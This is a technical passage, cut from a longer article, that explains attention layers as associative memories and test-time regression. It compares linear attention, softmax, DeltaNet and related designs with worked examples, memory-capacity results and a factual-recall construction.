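The memory should have returned 10. The result, 22, is larger than both stored values, so it isn't a blend of them, and a later layer that picked the nearest stored value would choose 20. Perpendicular keys would prevent this interference, but at most $d_k$ keys can be perpendicular to one another when each key has $d_k$ numbers.

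Softmax attention reduces the mixing in two ways. Its weights sum to 1, so the result lies between 10 and 20. The exponential also increases the difference between a good match and a moderate one. In linear attention, the second entry counts 60% as much as the first. If a softmax head multiplies the dot products by 10, the scores are 10 and 6, and the second entry counts only $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, as much.

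| Method | Query (1, 0), stored value 10 | Query (0.6, 0.8), stored value 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 22 | 26 |
| Softmax, dot products × 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Softmax, dot products × 10 | 10.2 | 19.8 |

Leaving out the exponential is only part of the problem, because softmax still mixes the entries heavily without the multiplier. The keys also have to be far enough apart, given how sharply the head weights them.

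### Fitting a function to the text so far

The matrix for the two entries above is $M = (22\;\;16)$. A better choice is $(10\;\;17.5)$, which returns 10 for the first key and 20 for the second. Linear regression would find it, because it looks for the matrix that makes the squared errors on the stored pairs as small as possible:

$$M = \Big(\sum_i v_i\,k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i\,k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

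Wang and colleagues point out that linear attention computes only the first factor and omits the second, which corrects for overlapping keys. This avoids inverting a matrix for every token, but makes linear attention a poor memory whenever the components of the keys are correlated.

They use this to describe a large family of sequence models, including softmax attention. In what they call test-time regression, a layer memorises the text so far by fitting a function $m$ that maps keys to values:

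$$\min_m \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \gamma_i\,\lVert v_i - m(k_i)\rVert^2$$

It then retrieves by applying $m$ to the query. "Test-time" means that the layer does this while reading a text, after ordinary training has finished. The designer chooses the weights $\gamma_i$, the kind of function and the method of fitting it.

| Layer | Weights on the stored pairs | Kind of function | Method of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
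| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | Ignores overlap between keys |
| Gated linear attention, Mamba-2 | Lower for older pairs | Linear | Ignores overlap between keys |
| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear | One gradient step per token |
| Softmax attention, normalised queries and keys | Higher for keys near the query | Constant | Exact |

DeltaNet checks what its memory already returns for a new key and corrects only the error:

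$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \beta\,(v - Mk)\,k^{\top}$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, storing the first pair gives $M = (10\;\;0)$. This matrix returns 6 for the second key, but the value should be 20. The layer therefore adds 14 times that key and gets $M = (18.4\;\;11.2)$. The memory now returns exactly 20 for the second key, but it returns 18.4 for the first instead of the correct 10.

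Softmax attention fits a much simpler function, a single constant $c$, but fits a new one for each query. If $\gamma_i$ is the exponential of the attention score, the constant with the smallest weighted error is

$$c = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\,v_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i}$$

which is the softmax average. A linear layer fits one map and uses it for any query. Softmax attention keeps all the data and averages the part near the query, so its memory grows with the text.

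This comparison also suggests a way to improve softmax attention. Because softmax attention takes a local average, it can't follow a trend beyond the data. If the keys 1, 2 and 3 have the values 10, 20 and 30, a query of 4 can't return more than 30. With weights of $e^{-(k-q)^2}$, it returns 29.5. Fitting a straight line near the query would give 40. Wang and colleagues derive a version of attention that does this, but they consider it impractical for all but the smallest problems because it solves a separate system of equations at each position.

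They compared several of these layers on artificial sequences of 256 vectors, with no learned parameters. The vectors changed quickly for the first quarter and more slowly after that. Linear attention had the largest errors. Exact regression with equal weights also did badly after the change, because it couldn't discount the old data. Softmax attention adapted quickly, and the version that fits local lines adapted even better. The test illustrates the theory well but doesn't show how the layers would compare in a language model.

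### New designs and how they forget

Several sequence models published in 2025 are variations on this regression problem. Gated DeltaNet adds gradual forgetting to DeltaNet. Wang and colleagues show that this forgetting is equivalent to penalising large numbers in $M$. Titans can replace the matrix with a small neural network and update that network by gradient descent while processing the input. MesaNet goes back to the exact least-squares solution. DeltaProduct takes several gradient steps per token instead of one.

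Not all of these came from Wang and colleagues, who discussed Gated DeltaNet and Titans as existing examples. But treating memory as an online learning problem did guide the design of both. The shared formula also shows options that nobody had tried, such as setting the penalty in Gated DeltaNet independently of the step size.

Even a good associative memory needs useful keys. For induction, each token's key has to include information about the previous token. In a transformer, an earlier attention head supplies this information. Many recurrent models instead use a short convolution to build each key from the current token and a few before it. Wang and colleagues report that removing the convolution severely reduces performance. They also report that adding one to a transformer can help, because the early layers no longer have to learn the copying step.

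Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, argues that we can predict how an attention layer will respond to an intervention from its rule for writing to memory, but not just from calling it an associative memory. Qiao shows that DeltaNet's rule is the same as the Rescorla-Wagner model, which psychologists developed in 1972 to explain how animals learn to associate a signal with an outcome. Psychologists had also devised experiments to distinguish such models, and Qiao adapted these experiments to attention layers.

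One experiment pairs a key with one value and later with another. A Python dictionary would overwrite the first value. In trained models, DeltaNet kept only 6.5% of the original association, while linear attention kept 68.9% and softmax attention 67.6%. Softmax attention can't overwrite anything, so both entries remain in the cache with similar keys, and it needs other information, such as position or context, to choose between them. This is consistent with Oh and Demberg's finding that language models left the old contents of a box in place and selected later which entry to read.

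DeltaNet and exact regression, as in MesaNet, are both designed to minimise the same kind of error, but they can return different values for a key that hasn't appeared again. Suppose two perpendicular keys $a$ and $b$ first appear together with the value 1, so the memory returns 0.5 for each. Then $a$ appears alone with the value 1. Exact regression fits both observations, so it returns 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. DeltaNet changes only what it stores for $a$, so it still returns 0.5 for $b$.

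Qiao also used the psychology literature to design a new layer, PH-attention, which learns faster about keys that have recently led to large errors. The layer did not affect accuracy when outcomes were very noisy. With less noise, accuracy rose in all ten training runs, but only by 0.0033. The experiments have been more useful for distinguishing existing layers than for improving on them.

### How much a memory can hold

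The number of pairs a matrix can store depends on how accurate the answer has to be. Qiao proves that if the memory must reproduce each value faithfully, its capacity grows in proportion to $d_k$. If it only has to return something closer to the right value than to any other, capacity grows at least as fast as $d_k^2/\log d_k$. For keys with 64 numbers, ignoring constant factors, these rates give 64 pairs and about 1,000 pairs. The second standard often applies to language models, which have to choose a token from a fixed vocabulary.

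The same reasoning applies to facts stored in a model's weights. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2025) proves that a matrix with $d^2$ parameters can store nearly $d^2$ associations between random vectors. It could store only $d$ if the vectors had to be perpendicular. In the paper's experiments, the largest number of associations that a matrix could learn with 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicts.

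They also construct a one-layer transformer that recalls facts without storing a complete answer at any position. The text contains a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. One head attends to "France", and its OV matrix raises the score of everything the model associates with France. Another head attends to "capital" and raises the score of every capital.

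| Possible answer | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Paris gets the highest score because it is the only answer in both groups. The queries and keys filter out the irrelevant tokens, and the OV matrices act as the memory. The feed-forward layer can store the facts instead, and the model can get every answer right if either part has enough parameters.

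Nichani and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the model goes through a stage in training when it uses only the relation. Asked for the capital of France, it would spread its guesses over capitals in general. They call this stage hallucination, but the proof doesn't show that hallucinations in large language models have the same cause.

### Choosing between the two descriptions

Kernel smoothing is usually enough to predict the errors of a single softmax head. It implies that the output can't go beyond the range of the values, that many weak matches can outweigh a strong one, and that two entries with the same key will blend. Associative memory leads to the same predictions because it uses the same formula, but it adds ideas about storage that are unnecessary for a softmax head with a full cache.

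Those ideas become useful when a model has to compress the text into a memory of fixed size. Its designers then need to know how many pairs will fit, which ones will interfere and what a new entry will erase. Kernel smoothing helps little with these questions, since a smoother keeps all its data. The memory description has also led to more working designs than kernel smoothing has. The main new design from kernel smoothing, attention with local lines, was too slow for practical use when Wang and colleagues proposed it.

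Supporters of both descriptions cite normalised queries and keys as a success. Wang and colleagues need normalisation to make attention a proper smoother, and Bricken and Pehlevan need it for sparse distributed memory. Engineers had introduced the technique before either paper, so neither theory predicted it. It also can't help us choose between the theories, because both require it for the same mathematical reason.

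Neither description identifies which features a head compares or what it does with the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has a head that matches rhymes and others that match the names of aunts. All of them can be described as smoothers or as recalling an item from a cue, so researchers still have to examine a head's features to learn that it responds to rhyme.
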